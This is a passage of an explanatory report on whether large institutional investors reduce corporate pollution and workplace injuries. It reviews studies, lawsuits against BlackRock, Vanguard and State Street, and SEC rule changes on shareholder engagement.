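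Tallarita also argues that index funds bear only a fraction of the social cost of climate change. Suppose an emissions cut would cost a company $10 billion and prevent $60 billion of damage worldwide, including $6 billion to other companies in a fund's portfolio. The other $54 billion would have fallen on households, governments and businesses the fund does not own. A fund with 5% of every company in its portfolio would lose $500 million and save $300 million, so it would oppose the cut even though the benefit to the world is six times the cost. With these numbers, the fund would support the cut only if more than a sixth of the damage fell on companies in its portfolio.

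Condon's estimate for BlackRock, a $9.7 billion benefit against a $6.3 billion loss, looks more favourable, but not by a wide margin. If other oil producers replaced about 35% of the emissions that Exxon and Chevron gave up, and the benefit shrank in proportion, the gain would disappear. (BlackRock would earn some of it back through its shares in those producers.)

Conflicts between a manager's funds are harder to resolve with better data. Suppose an emissions cut takes $20 billion off the value of oil companies and adds $30 billion to the rest of the market. A manager's broad fund, which owns 5% of the whole market, gains $500 million. Its energy fund, which owns another 1% of the oil companies, loses $200 million. The manager's clients are $300 million better off in total, but the manager owes a separate duty to the investors in each fund and can't make one group pay for the other's gain.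 Tallarita expects such conflicts to hamper any ambitious climate strategy, because the large managers advise dozens of funds with opposing interests.

Tallarita's *Fiduciary Deadlock* examines the conflict within a company, using a hypothetical emissions cut at ExxonMobil. Investment advisers owe duties to the investors in their funds, corporate managers to their shareholders, and controlling shareholders to minority shareholders. An order to lose money for the benefit of other companies brings these duties into conflict. Tallarita concludes that portfolio primacy cannot deliver ambitious social and environmental goals under existing law.

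Supporters of universal ownership reply that an owner who bears part of the wider harm still has more reason for care than one who bears none. They add that a manager who runs both an energy fund and a broad fund can vote the two funds' shares differently, and that pension funds mostly avoid the conflict. Gordon's version of the argument concentrates on risks that threaten nearly every fund at once, where the interests of different clients are closest.

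The word "deadlock" also makes the law sound more settled than it is. Coffee (2021) described "remaining legal uncertainty" over how fiduciaries may use environmental and social information, and expected controversy over decisions made for a portfolio as a whole.

These answers work better for pension funds than for index managers. If a manager's funds vote separately, for instance, fewer votes back any demand, and it is still unclear which fund the manager's staff speak for when they meet the company. The fee problem also remains, since the manager would keep only a tiny fraction of any gain.

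Tallarita's criticism matters less for injuries at a single plant, because universal ownership gives investors little extra reason to prevent them. For such injuries, the case for large owners depends on their patience or their values.

### Funds that choose better companies without changing them

Socially responsible funds should be a favourable test of whether owners' values are enough to change how companies behave, since the funds' customers have asked for better conduct as well as returns. *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?* (Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues, 2023) found that these funds chose companies that did better on pollution, workplace safety, employee satisfaction and board diversity. But it found no significant change in the companies' behaviour as a result of the funds' investment.

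Heath and colleagues used two tests to see whether socially responsible funds improve the conduct of the companies they own. The first compared companies across the market. The second used a shock that changed how much money the funds had to invest, for reasons unrelated to the companies' conduct. This helps separate influence from selection, because a fund that suddenly receives more money has to buy shares whether or not it expects a clean-up. If ownership by these funds improves conduct, the companies they buy should then improve more than others. The researchers found no significant sign that they did.

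A fund can be honest about its holdings and still have no influence on them. Suppose the companies in a responsible fund release an average of 60 tonnes of pollutants a year and other companies release 100. Five years later, the averages are 50 and 90. The fund can truthfully advertise a cleaner portfolio in both years, but its companies cut their pollution by the same 10 tonnes as the others. Heath and colleagues call this "impact washing" and distinguish it from greenwashing, in which the fund would not hold cleaner companies.

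Heath and colleagues report that all of the funds claim to choose companies on environmental and social grounds, and that 81% also claim to engage with companies to improve their conduct. But the researchers found little evidence that the funds used shareholder proposals to do so.

Savers who buy such a fund to reduce pollution may therefore not get the reduction they are paying for. They may also feel less need to support regulation or give to campaigners, in which case the funds would do some harm. That is speculation, since the study measured companies, not savers.

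The study's failure to find a significant change does not prove there was none, particularly if a fund holds a small part of each company. Shareholder proposals also reveal little about private talks, which Dyck and colleagues think are the main channel of influence. A fund with a responsible label is not the same as a large, patient owner, and Dyck and colleagues' strongest results were for pension funds.

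Heath and colleagues looked at pollution and safety, while Dyck and colleagues looked at scores. This difference is a good reason to suspect that some of the improvement in scores came from better paperwork, or from investors choosing companies that were already improving.

### The retreat from joint engagement

Investors can reduce the free-rider problem by working together. If ten of them share an engineer, each pays $20,000 instead of $200,000. Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors that engages with the largest corporate emitters, worked on this principle. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative asked its members for a broader commitment to manage their portfolios in line with net zero emissions.

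The largest American asset managers have left investor climate groups or reduced their involvement. Vanguard quit the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in December 2022. In February 2024, State Street and JPMorgan Chase's fund arm left Climate Action 100+, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international business. BlackRock left the Net Zero initiative in January 2025, and the initiative suspended its activities a few days later. The retreat was mainly American, as many European investors and pension funds stayed in Climate Action 100+.

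Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024, nine months after the departures from Climate Action 100+, so the lawsuit cannot explain them. Republican politicians had, however, been threatening the firms for years. State Street said it left because the coalition's new requirements conflicted with its independence in voting.

In the complaint summarised in Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* (2024), the states accuse the three managers of using their shares in competing coal producers to reduce coal output. When every producer in a market cuts output, customers pay more, and an investor with shares in all the producers can profit. The states allege that the managers broke the main US antitrust laws, the Clayton Act by misusing their shareholdings and the Sherman Act by agreeing to act together. Under this theory, a stake in every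 competitor, which is the universal owner's supposed virtue, is grounds for suspicion.

On 1 August 2025, a federal judge allowed most of a multi-state lawsuit against the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street to proceed. He found that the states had plausibly alleged an agreement among the managers, citing their decisions to join climate initiatives at around the same time, their "shared moral imperative to combat climate change", and their votes against coal company directors over poor disclosure of climate risk. At this stage, a US judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so the ruling did not establish that the managers had conspired or that they had caused coal output to fall. BlackRock called the theory "absurd" and State Street called the suit baseless, according to ESG Today's *Texas Judge Greenlights Multi-State Lawsuit Accusing BlackRock, Vanguard,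 State Street*.

The states and the academic sceptics can hardly both be entirely right about these firms. Bebchuk and Hirst say the firms spend almost nothing on stewardship and defer to executives, while the states say they are powerful and determined enough to shrink an industry.

Vanguard settled in February 2026. It denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $29.5 million and to accept "Passivity Commitments" for five years. They cover its US funds, and several of them remove means of influence that investors elsewhere still have:

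- Vanguard may not urge any company to take a particular course of conduct to reduce carbon emissions.
- It may not sell shares, or threaten to, as a way of getting a company to do something.
- It must leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, whose signatories had the stronger link with good scores in Dyck and colleagues' study.
- It may not take part in any organisation that advocates specific output or emissions targets.

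Vanguard must also engage and vote solely in the financial interests of the investors in its funds, which the settlement defines as the best long-term returns for investors in *each* fund. This largely rules out portfolio primacy, because one fund may not accept a loss so that another can gain. Vanguard can still press for safer refineries where safety improves those returns. The ban on emissions advocacy covers carbon, not injuries or toxic leaks, but the ban on threatening to sell applies to every subject.

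BlackRock and State Street kept fighting the case, and in May 2026 they were still asking the judge to narrow the claims. They argued that their investments affected household electricity prices only through too many other markets and companies, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc* (2024). Texas is the lead plaintiff, but its attorney general, Ken Paxton, is leaving office. Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues (2026) report in *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* that his elected successor, Nathan Johnson, intends to review all of Paxton's lawsuits. Johnson could withdraw Texas, but the 12 other states listed in the Missouri Attorney General's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) with Vanguard could continue without it.

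Fund managers also risk losing customers. A 2021 Texas law banned state bodies from contracting with companies that divest from fossil fuels, and the state kept BlackRock on a blacklist until 2025. *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) describes how the firm has since won back the state's Republican leaders while investing in data centres and the gas plants that power them. If a manager earns $40,000 from a 1% improvement in a large company, losing one state's business could easily cost it more than the fees it gains from years of successful stewardship.

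### New limits on engagement and proposals

Federal regulators have made it riskier for large investors to press companies, even when they act alone. An investor that owns more than 5% of a US company must disclose its stake, but if it does not seek to influence control, it can usually file a short form, Schedule 13G, instead of the more demanding Schedule 13D. In February 2025, SEC staff warned that an investor could lose the short form by pressuring managers, for instance by making its support for directors depend on a change in environmental or social policy. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies while they worked out what they could still say. They later resumed the meetings, but an investor that cannot tell managers it will vote against directors if they refuse a request has less leverage.

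The SEC went further in October 2026 with a report on the 2021 campaign at ExxonMobil, in which a small hedge fund, Engine No. 1, won three board seats with the support of much larger investors, including the Big Three. That campaign counts against the claim that index managers always defer. Law360's *SEC Says Climate-Tied Investor Actions May Pose Legal Risk* reports that the SEC warned institutions that joining forces to influence companies could bring them additional scrutiny. Kusnetz (2026), in *SEC Issues Warning to Investment Firms That Challenged ExxonMobil*, describes the document as a rare "report of investigation" into the largest asset managers and state pension funds. The inclusion of pension funds matters because they have the best claim to be both patient and free of conflicts between funds.

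Abolishing Rule 14a-8, as proposed, would weaken investors who act in public. No US state currently requires boards to publish shareholder proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*, so without the rule companies could generally leave them out unless their own rules said otherwise. More than a dozen state treasurers objected that the changes would suppress shareholder governance.

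Two less prominent changes would add to the effect. Shareholders who sign a company's voting form authorise it to cast their votes. The SEC wants to let companies cast more of those votes at their own discretion on proposals left out of the official papers, unless shareholders opt out. The SEC (2026) also proposed to end the filing of notices in which large investors publicly urge others to vote a certain way. Both changes are still proposals, as is the abolition of the rule itself.

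In late 2026, a large American asset manager can still meet companies, vote against directors and ask about safety. It takes a greater legal risk than in 2021 if it coordinates with rivals, ties its vote to a specific demand or pursues climate goals for their own sake. The states and the SEC seem to have acted because they thought earlier engagement had worked, and their actions are not evidence that it failed. But favourable evidence from before 2024 may overstate what American investors can do now, because they had more freedom to act then.

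### Where the two views part

The most basic disagreement is whether large owners reduce harm or only raise safety and environmental scores. If they reduce harm, plants should release less pollution and injure fewer workers after a long-term investor buys a stake, and the decline should be larger than at similar plants without such an investor. Sceptics expect scores to rise without this decline, or expect the decline to have begun before the investment.

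Supporters also disagree about which owners matter. Some think patience is enough, so even an index fund with no interest in the environment should favour precautions that pay off slowly. Others think the owner's values matter too, in which case a Dutch pension fund should have an effect that an equally patient American fund does not. Some studies have found more injuries at companies with certain institutional owners, which would be hard to explain if all institutional ownership improved safety.

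Investors have the most reason to act, and the most public support, after a disaster. Dyck and colleagues' Deepwater Horizon test covered too short a period to settle whether the improvement lasts. Sceptics expect investors to lose interest once the news coverage ends, because the fees that discouraged close oversight before the accident have not changed. Supporters can answer that new equipment and binding standards stay in place after investors lose interest.

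Finally, large owners may lack the votes to force change. At a founder-controlled company, even a pension fund with 10% of the shares, strong values and a 30-year horizon could not win a vote against the founder.

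## Whether pollution falls at the plants these owners hold

A company can raise its environmental score by writing a policy, without reducing pollution at its plants. Since the 1980s, American regulators have collected figures on toxic releases in the Toxics Release Inventory, which now covers more than 600 chemicals. A newer federal programme covers greenhouse gases from sites that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year. With figures for individual plants, researchers can compare two plants that belong to the same company, so investors' preference for well-run companies cannot explain any difference between them.

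### Bigger stakes and lower releases

Investors may care more about pollution near their own offices, where they and their clients breathe the air. Kim, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *Institutional Investors and Corporate Environmental, Social, and Governance Policies*, tested this idea on 5,049 American plants between 1994 and 2010. For each plant, they measured the share of the parent company owned by institutions within 150 miles. Among plants with the same parent in the same year, toxic releases were about 4.7% lower for each extra percentage point of local ownership. This is a strong link, since local institutions held only 3% of the parent's shares at the average plant.

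The difference came from chemicals plants released on site. Local ownership had no significant link with how much waste plants sent elsewhere, which makes sense if the owners cared about their own surroundings.

The link also varied with the type of owner. Most of these stakes were tiny, so the table shows the reduction in pollution associated with an extra tenth of a percentage point of ownership. The categories overlap. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

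| Type of local owner | Average stake in the parent company | Lower releases per extra 0.1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Public pension funds | 0.1% | 3.6%* |
| Socially responsible funds | 0.2% | 2.0%* |
| Institutions of neither kind | 2.6% | 0.5%* |
| Hedge funds | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Dedicated institutions | 0.4% | 1.0%* |
| Transient institutions | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ownership by public pension funds and socially responsible funds had a significantly stronger link with low releases than ownership by other institutions. The evidence that patience matters is much weaker. The link is statistically significant for dedicated owners but not for transient owners, yet the two estimates are nearly the same size, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.75).

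The local owners may also not have caused the lower releases. To test this, Kim and colleagues looked at 28 mergers in which a distant institution took over a local one, so that some plants lost a local owner for reasons unrelated to their pollution. Releases rose at those plants relative to the same company's other plants. But the estimate is implausibly large, since it implies that releases nearly quadrupled when one small shareholder stopped being local. The method may exaggerate changes at plants that report almost no pollution in some years. The researchers claim only a statistical association between local ownership and lower releases.

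Larger stakes held by the Big Three, the owners sceptics doubt most, are also linked to lower emissions at large companies. *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (Ormazabal, Azar and colleagues, 2020) covers companies in 24 developed countries from 2005 to 2018. Among the large companies in the MSCI World index, a rise of 2.1 percentage points in the Big Three's combined stake was associated with about 2% lower greenhouse gas emissions the following year. There was no such link among smaller companies.

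The pattern looks like the result of pressure. It appeared only where the Big Three held more than about 3% or 4% of the shares, and it grew stronger in later years, as the managers promised to do more about climate change. The managers also seem to have considered emissions when choosing which companies to contact. BlackRock held calls or meetings with 1,458 companies in the year to June 2019, about 9% of those it held shares in, and it was more likely to contact heavy emitters.

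These results count against the view that index managers do almost nothing, but they have serious weaknesses. The emissions are company-wide totals, which fall when a company sells a power station, even if the station keeps running under a new owner. A data vendor estimated emissions for companies that did not publish them. Governments and campaigners may also have put the most pressure on the same large companies that the Big Three were buying.

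Ormazabal and colleagues looked for a causal effect by using the cutoff for the Russell 2000, an index of smaller American companies. The Big Three tend to hold more of a company just inside the index than of a slightly larger one just outside it. Companies that gained Big Three ownership by entering the index later emitted less. However, a company can enter the index because its business is shrinking, and a shrinking business also emits less. Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026), in *Influence without Activism*, instead used emissions from individual American plants and found no significant link with Big Three ownership.

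### When pension funds made demands

In November 2014, New York City's five public pension funds launched the Boardroom Accountability Project. Without warning, they filed shareholder proposals at many companies at once, asking for "proxy access", which lets long-term shareholders nominate directors in the company's own voting papers. The funds chose some companies because of executive pay or a lack of board diversity, and others because of climate change. They picked the climate targets largely from a list of the companies with the biggest coal, oil and gas reserves.

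Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma (2026), in *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing*, paired each climate target with a company that the campaign had left alone. The two companies in a pair were in the same broad industry and had similar profitability, market valuations and environmental scores. The researchers then followed the releases of each chemical at each plant from three years before the campaign reached the target to three years after. This is a difference-in-differences study, and the estimated effect, on a logarithmic scale, was −0.162. Converted to a percentage, the reduction is

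$$1 - e^{-0.162} = 0.149$$

or about 15%, measured relative to each plant's sales. Releases at the two groups of plants had moved together before the campaign. Afterwards they drew apart gradually, as one would expect if the targets were installing equipment.

Plants report their own releases, so a reported fall could reflect a change in bookkeeping. But government air monitors within two miles of the targets' plants also recorded less carbon monoxide and less PM2.5, the fine particles that do most harm to the lungs. PM2.5 fell by 29.5% of its earlier average, a surprisingly large drop given that traffic and other businesses produce the same particles. The readings are therefore stronger evidence that the air improved than of how much the campaign contributed.

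The targets' plants cut pollution without making less, as their output, sales and employment did not change relative to the matched plants. They altered equipment and processes, trained staff to reduce waste and put in systems to prevent leaks. Among power companies, which have to report what they spend on pollution control, the targets spent more on new equipment. The result also held when the researchers left out bankrupt companies, plants that had stopped reporting and companies that moved a lot of production abroad.

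Companies seem to have responded to the specific issue over which the campaign targeted them. Those targeted over pay or diversity did not reduce their pollution, although they received the same request for proxy access. The New York funds also held shares in the matched companies, so their ownership alone was not enough to produce the improvement.

The targeted companies had reason to listen because California's two largest public funds, CalPERS and CalSTRS, backed the campaign, and with New York they managed more than $650 billion. The funds coordinated their talks with companies, attended annual meetings and wrote to other shareholders asking for support. Companies eventually adopted nearly 90% of the proposals, many without a vote.

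The main weakness is that the funds did not choose their targets at random. The targets were larger than the comparison companies, so anything else that affected the biggest owners of fossil fuels after 2014 could be mistaken for an effect of the campaign. Naaraayanan and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that the same demands would work on companies picked at random.

A campaign like this would also be harder to repeat, because it depended on shareholder proposals, public letters to other investors and cooperation between large funds, all of which the SEC moved to restrict in 2026.

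### Who paid for the clean-up

New York's campaign seems to have been expensive for the companies it targeted. Their profitability fell by 3.3 percentage points relative to the matched companies, which had averaged 5.1% before the campaign. Their operating expenses rose by about 21%. Their operating income fell by an estimated 12%, but that result was not statistically significant.

The share price response was negative too. Naaraayanan and colleagues found that after the funds publicly asked other shareholders for support, shares in the first group of targets did worse than standard models predicted by 0.43% to 0.49% a day. This would add up to roughly 9% over the 20 days studied.

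Some of this loss probably had other causes. The price of oil fell by more than half between mid-2014 and early 2016, and the funds had picked companies for the size of their fossil fuel reserves. Comparing these companies with others in the same broad industry removes only part of this problem, because companies with larger reserves had more to lose. Investors may also have disliked proxy access itself. Even so, the study provides no evidence that the financial gains from the clean-up covered its cost.

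That counts against the simplest argument for patient ownership, that long-term owners want precautions because they eventually raise profits. The researchers followed companies for three years, longer than the refinery's new pipes took to pay for themselves, and found only costs. If share prices leave out distant benefits, as the horizon argument assumes, a fall in the price does not prove that the spending was a mistake. Equipment that lasts for decades may still pay off later, but nobody has yet measured those gains.

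The study's results are easier to reconcile with the argument about universal owners, which does not depend on the targeted company gaining. New York's funds owned shares in more than 3,000 American companies, some of which may have benefited from cleaner air through healthier workers or lower insurance costs. The study did not measure those benefits, so it cannot show whether the funds gained overall. Its results fit best with the argument about values. Members of the New York funds vote for some of the trustees and may have been willing to give up some return for less pollution, though the taxpayers who back the funds may not agree.

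### The same kind of fund under different politicians

American public pension funds have similar obligations but answer to politicians with very different views on climate change. Kahn and colleagues used this contrast to separate the effect of an owner's values from the effect of being a pension fund. They studied 29 state funds and the greenhouse gas emissions of 5,241 American plants between 2010 and 2021.

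They counted a fund as "green" if Democrats controlled it, judging control by either the trustees or the state's governor. With the trustee measure, a fund can be partly green. If 60% of its trustees are Democrats and the rest Republicans, a 1% stake in a company adds 0.6 percentage points to the company's green ownership and 0.4 to its non-green ownership.

In the main tests, each additional percentage point of green ownership was associated with 3.1% to 3.6% lower emissions at the company's plants over the next four years. Emissions did not fall significantly where other public pension funds held more of the company, and in some tests they rose.

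Real differences in green ownership are usually smaller than a percentage point. A quarter of the companies in the data had 0.4% or less, and a quarter had 1.3% or more. Using the basic trustee estimate of 3.4% per point, moving from the lower figure to the higher one would reduce emissions by

$$(1.3 - 0.4) \times 3.4\% \approx 3.1\%$$

At the average plant, which emits about 500,000 tonnes a year, that is roughly 15,000 tonnes. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 1% to 5%. But the average plant in the study cut its emissions by only 1.8% over four years, so an effect of 3%, the middle of that range, would be substantial for owners with so few shares.

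Funds may choose companies that are already planning to cut emissions. Kahn and colleagues dealt with this by looking for changes in green ownership that were unrelated to the companies, such as those caused by state elections. If Democrats win control of a state, its pension fund may immediately become green while holding the same shares. The result of an election in Wisconsin is unlikely to depend on a company's emissions plans for a refinery in Louisiana.

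The other source is rebalancing. Suppose a fund has $100 billion and aims to keep half in shares. Its bonds, property and other investments then rise from $50 billion to $55 billion, while its shares stay at $50 billion. The fund now has $105 billion, so it buys another $2.5 billion of shares to bring them back to half. It buys because its other investments rose, not because of good news about a particular company. The researchers used the returns on each fund's other investments to predict its shareholdings, and the results hardly changed when they replaced actual ownership with these predictions.

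This method does not fully solve the problem, because the prediction for each company starts from the number of shares the fund held a year earlier and adjusts it up or down. If green funds have long preferred companies that are likely to cut emissions, the predicted holdings will reflect that preference too. But the link still held when the researchers compared each plant with itself over time, which makes a lasting preference a less likely explanation.

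Party control is also a rough measure of a fund's environmental preferences. A Democratic governor of Alabama may care less about emissions than one in California, and the researchers classed most trustees elected by public employees as Democrats without knowing their politics. Funds with more Democratic trustees wrote more about climate change in their annual reports, which supports the measure, but the voting evidence is mixed. Green funds were 9 percentage points more likely than others to vote for an environmental proposal when classed by the governor's party, but 13 points less likely when classed by their trustees' party.

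Companies with more green owners did not receive more environmental proposals, and the proposals they did receive were no more likely to pass. Kahn and colleagues conclude that managers adjust to what their shareholders want without a public fight. Talks with managers may help, since nearly all of the effect on emissions came from the three largest green funds, CalPERS, CalSTRS and New York State's retirement fund. Each percentage point of a company's shares held by these three was associated with 5.9% lower emissions, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.3% for the smaller green funds. These three funds also wrote publicly to other shareholders about how to vote, so "without activism" slightly understates what they did.

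### Whether patience is enough

In Kahn and colleagues' study of pension funds, only the green funds' holdings were associated with lower emissions. The green and non-green funds had the same kind of long-term obligations, although the researchers did not compare their churn ratios. If patience were enough to make owners demand lower emissions, it should not matter which party controls a fund, so the result suggests that an owner also has to want the reduction.

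The contrast between green and non-green ownership is less sharp in some other results. In the test that used both the governor's party and predicted holdings, emissions fell by 3.3% per point of green ownership and 1.0% per point of non-green ownership, and the margins of error overlap. Some estimates based on whole-company emissions showed larger reductions with non-green ownership than with green, though these estimates were very imprecise.

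The effect of a fund's values is also hard to separate from the effect of its size. The three green funds behind the result are among the largest in the country. The smaller green funds had no more detectable effect than the non-green ones, so an owner may need to be large or vocal enough for managers to know what it wants.

Other studies also suggest that environmental performance depends on more than an owner's time horizon. Ormazabal and colleagues compared each company with itself over time and found that, of the Big Three, only BlackRock's and State Street's holdings were associated with lower emissions. Vanguard's index funds are as long-term as BlackRock's, but Vanguard had made the weakest public commitments on the environment. Other long-term investors' holdings were also associated with lower emissions, but less strongly than the Big Three's. In Kim and colleagues' data, being a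 public pension fund mattered much more than being a dedicated owner. Dyck and colleagues had already found that foreign owners' influence on environmental scores depended on the norms of their home countries.

An owner's good intentions do not seem to be enough to change a company's behaviour either. The responsible funds that Heath and colleagues studied had no detectable effect on how companies behaved. New York's funds got better results at companies where they made a demand about climate change than at companies whose shares they simply held.

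Patience may still make a demand more effective. Managers could not expect New York's funds to lose interest and sell, so they had little to gain by delaying. But owners do not have to be patient to reduce pollution. Akey and Appel and, separately, Chu and Zhao found that companies also polluted less after campaigns by hedge funds, which usually want quick profits. Naaraayanan and colleagues describe those improvements as a by-product of more efficient operations, whereas New York's targets invested in pollution control.

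Greenhouse gas emissions are a harder test than leaks of whether patient owners make a difference. Most of the damage from emissions falls on people outside the company, so even an owner who keeps the shares for 50 years has little financial reason to prevent it, whereas a leak that stops production hurts the owner directly. Patience could therefore matter more for accidents than for carbon emissions.

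### Where the pollution may go instead

A plant can cut its emissions without reducing total pollution. Power stations have to report how much electricity they generate, so Kahn and colleagues could check how the stations cut emissions. At those that did, output fell by almost the same percentage, so very little of the reduction came from cleaner production. Companies with more green owners were also no more likely to increase their patents for climate technology.

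This part of the study covered every power station that cut its emissions, whoever owned it, so it does not show that green owners caused the lower output. If they did, the benefit depends on which plants replaced the lost electricity. If a coal plant cuts its emissions by a million tonnes by running less, and a gas plant that emits half as much per unit of electricity replaces that output, total emissions fall by only half a million tonnes. If another coal plant replaces it, total emissions may not fall at all. A deliberate cut in output would also resemble the cuts that Texas and other states accuse the Big Three of causing at coal producers.

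Companies may also concentrate on the pollutants their owners talk about. Green ownership was not consistently linked to releases of lead, nickel, ammonia, chromium or toluene, which investors rarely mention. The New York campaign fits this idea poorly, because it was about climate change but reduced toxic releases. One explanation is that the campaign was a stronger threat, and that companies overhauling a plant to satisfy it reduced several kinds of pollution at once.

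American data don't cover what the same companies do abroad. In *Socially responsible investing and multinationals' pollution*, Gianinazzi, Girard and colleagues (2024) therefore used satellite images to measure how green the vegetation was near 52,806 plants belonging to 911 American multinationals. Pollution damages leaves, and the researchers confirmed that greenness fell slightly when nearby factories reported more toxic releases. It also fell for up to four months after chemical spills.

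Vegetation became greener near a company's plants when signatories of the Principles for Responsible Investment owned more of its shares, but only in countries belonging to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. The researchers found no link elsewhere. The abstract of a later version, *Socially responsible investing and multinationals' environmental harm*, reports that conditions outside the OECD deteriorated.

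Wealthier countries tend to have stricter rules and better monitoring, so investors can more easily tell whether a company has kept a promise. A worse possibility is that companies satisfy their investors by moving dirty work to places where nobody is checking. The satellite data can't show whether this happens, because only 4,353 of the plants were outside the OECD and greenness is a weak indicator of pollution. The researchers also applied a single list of plants, from December 2023, to every year since 2006. If a company had sold its dirtiest plants before that date, they would be missing from the study.

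The study tests stated values rather than patience, and many of the statements may have meant little. In the study's 2025 text, 60% of the signatories reported only basic involvement with the Principles.

A company can lower its reported emissions by selling a polluting plant, even if the plant pollutes just as much under its new owner. For example, if a company emits 1 million tonnes a year and sells a plant that emits 700,000 of them, its reported emissions fall by 70%. Duchin, Gao and Xu found that companies that made such sales appeared to earn higher ESG ratings, even though emissions at the plants they sold did not fall.

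Plant sales are common. In Kahn and colleagues' data, about 24% of plants changed hands within four years. The researchers kept following plants after a sale, so their main result does not depend on companies selling plants. They also found no sign that companies with more green owners sold more plants, and emissions changed by similar amounts at plants that companies kept and those they sold. But any study that uses company totals, including the one on the Big Three, may count a sale as a reduction in emissions.

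A company can also move pollution to a supplier by buying a component that is dirty to produce instead of making it. Steimer (2026) describes research on this by Yan, Zhang and Li, who recommend that investors press for better information about suppliers and closer oversight of them.

### Selling the shares or keeping them

Some investors respond to pollution by divesting, or selling their shares in the companies responsible. Maine and New York have sold fossil fuel shares, while the Californian funds CalPERS and CalSTRS argue that they have more influence with "a seat at the table". The evidence from plants mostly supports the Californian funds' argument.

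A green fund could make its own portfolio cleaner but increase pollution by selling its shares in a company that pollutes. Suppose one of the three largest green funds sells a 0.3% stake to a buyer with no interest in emissions. If we apply the estimate of 5.9% per percentage point for these funds, the company's plants would emit about 1.8% more after four years than if the fund had kept the shares. This calculation assumes that the estimate is accurate and that selling has the opposite effect to buying. Nobody has tested the second assumption directly.

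Selling would do more good if it made raising money more expensive for polluters. That is more likely with bonds than with shares, because companies regularly borrow again to repay old debts. Smith School of Business' *Patient Capital Is Abandoning Polluters* summarises a study by Dudley and Kim of American companies between 2012 and 2021. In the year after an unusually large toxic release, institutions sold 7% to 40% of their holdings in the company's bonds, depending on the type of investor. Where the best-informed investors sold, bond prices fell by a lasting 1.3%. The resulting rise in borrowing costs gives companies a reason to avoid such releases, but the summary reports no evidence that they released less afterwards.

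An investor can combine the two approaches by keeping its shares and votes while refusing to buy new bonds until the company improves. Whether it should keep the shares depends on whether it will use them to influence the company. In these studies, most of the influence came from large funds that made their wishes known and had some support from other investors. A small fund that never contacts the company gives up little influence by selling. A large fund that keeps its shares and gets the company to improve may have to accept lower profits from it, as New York's funds apparently did, and needs members or taxpayers willing to bear that cost.

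## Whether workplaces become safer

Injuries cost a company more directly than carbon emissions do, since the company may have to pay higher insurance premiums, train a replacement or stop a production line. Injuries are also common enough that researchers can test whether they become rarer under particular kinds of owner.

### How American employers count injuries

Employers have to log the injuries and illnesses that meet the recording rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. A case generally counts if the worker needs medical treatment beyond first aid, misses work or has to switch to lighter duties. The standard injury rate, which Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How To Compute Your Firm’s Incidence Rate for Safety Management* explains, is

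$$\text{injury rate} = \frac{\text{recordable cases} \times 200{,}000}{\text{hours worked}}$$

A plant with 12 cases in 800,000 hours of work has a rate of 12 × 200,000 ÷ 800,000 = 3.0. The 200,000 hours stand for 100 people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, so this plant had three cases per 100 full-time workers.

Private employers recorded an average of 2.3 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026). The rate was 4.4 in transportation and warehousing and 0.3 in finance and insurance. An investor who prefers banks to warehouse companies will therefore seem to own safer companies, so researchers have to compare similar workplaces.

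Studies also need many workplaces because chance alone can change a single plant's rate considerably. A plant that averages 12 cases a year will often have as few as 9 or as many as 15, which moves its rate between about 2.3 and 3.8.

The rate treats a cut that needs stitches and the loss of a hand as one case each, and the national figures leave out deaths, which the Bureau counts separately. Because employers keep their own logs, a company can lower its rate by discouraging workers from reporting injuries. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026), a review of 80 studies, warns that tying a chief executive's pay to safety figures can discourage reporting.

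### Fewer injuries under attentive owners

*Institutional investors and workplace safety* (Chung, Choi and Pham, 2025) found significantly lower injury and illness rates at American companies with more institutional ownership. The link was strongest where the company had dedicated investors near its workplaces and where unions covered many of the workers. These companies also invested in safety and had more employee-friendly cultures.

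The result resembles Kim and colleagues' finding on local owners and toxic releases. Investors who live near a plant can easily visit it and may hear about its accidents. But they may also have bought shares in local companies they already knew were well run.

One way to test whether owners make companies safer, or just choose safer companies, is to look at what happens when the owners are distracted. Suppose a pension fund holds shares in airlines and in a chemical company. If airline shares fall sharply, the fund's staff will probably pay less attention to the chemical company. The fall doesn't directly affect the chemical plants, so if injuries there rise, the fund's inattention is a plausible cause.

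In *Institutional shareholder distraction and workplace safety*, Chowdhury, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how distracted a company's institutional owners were, using extreme returns on the owners' shares in unrelated industries. When distraction rose by one standard deviation, the injury rate rose by about 11% of its average. The increase was larger at companies with weak governance and at those that outsiders knew less about. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that managers put more weight on short-term results when their owners are not watching.

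This is the best evidence that institutional owners prevent injuries, but it is not conclusive. The shock to the airlines may also have affected the chemical company, as a jump in the oil price would. The study also tests the effect of owners' attention, which is different from patience. If an index fund never sells its shares but also never contacts the company, a distraction cannot reduce its oversight.

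Neukirchen, Köchling and Posch used similar shocks in *Institutional distraction and illegal business practices*. They found that managers committed significantly more misconduct towards stakeholders, including employees and customers, when institutional owners were distracted.

### Fewer violations under patient owners

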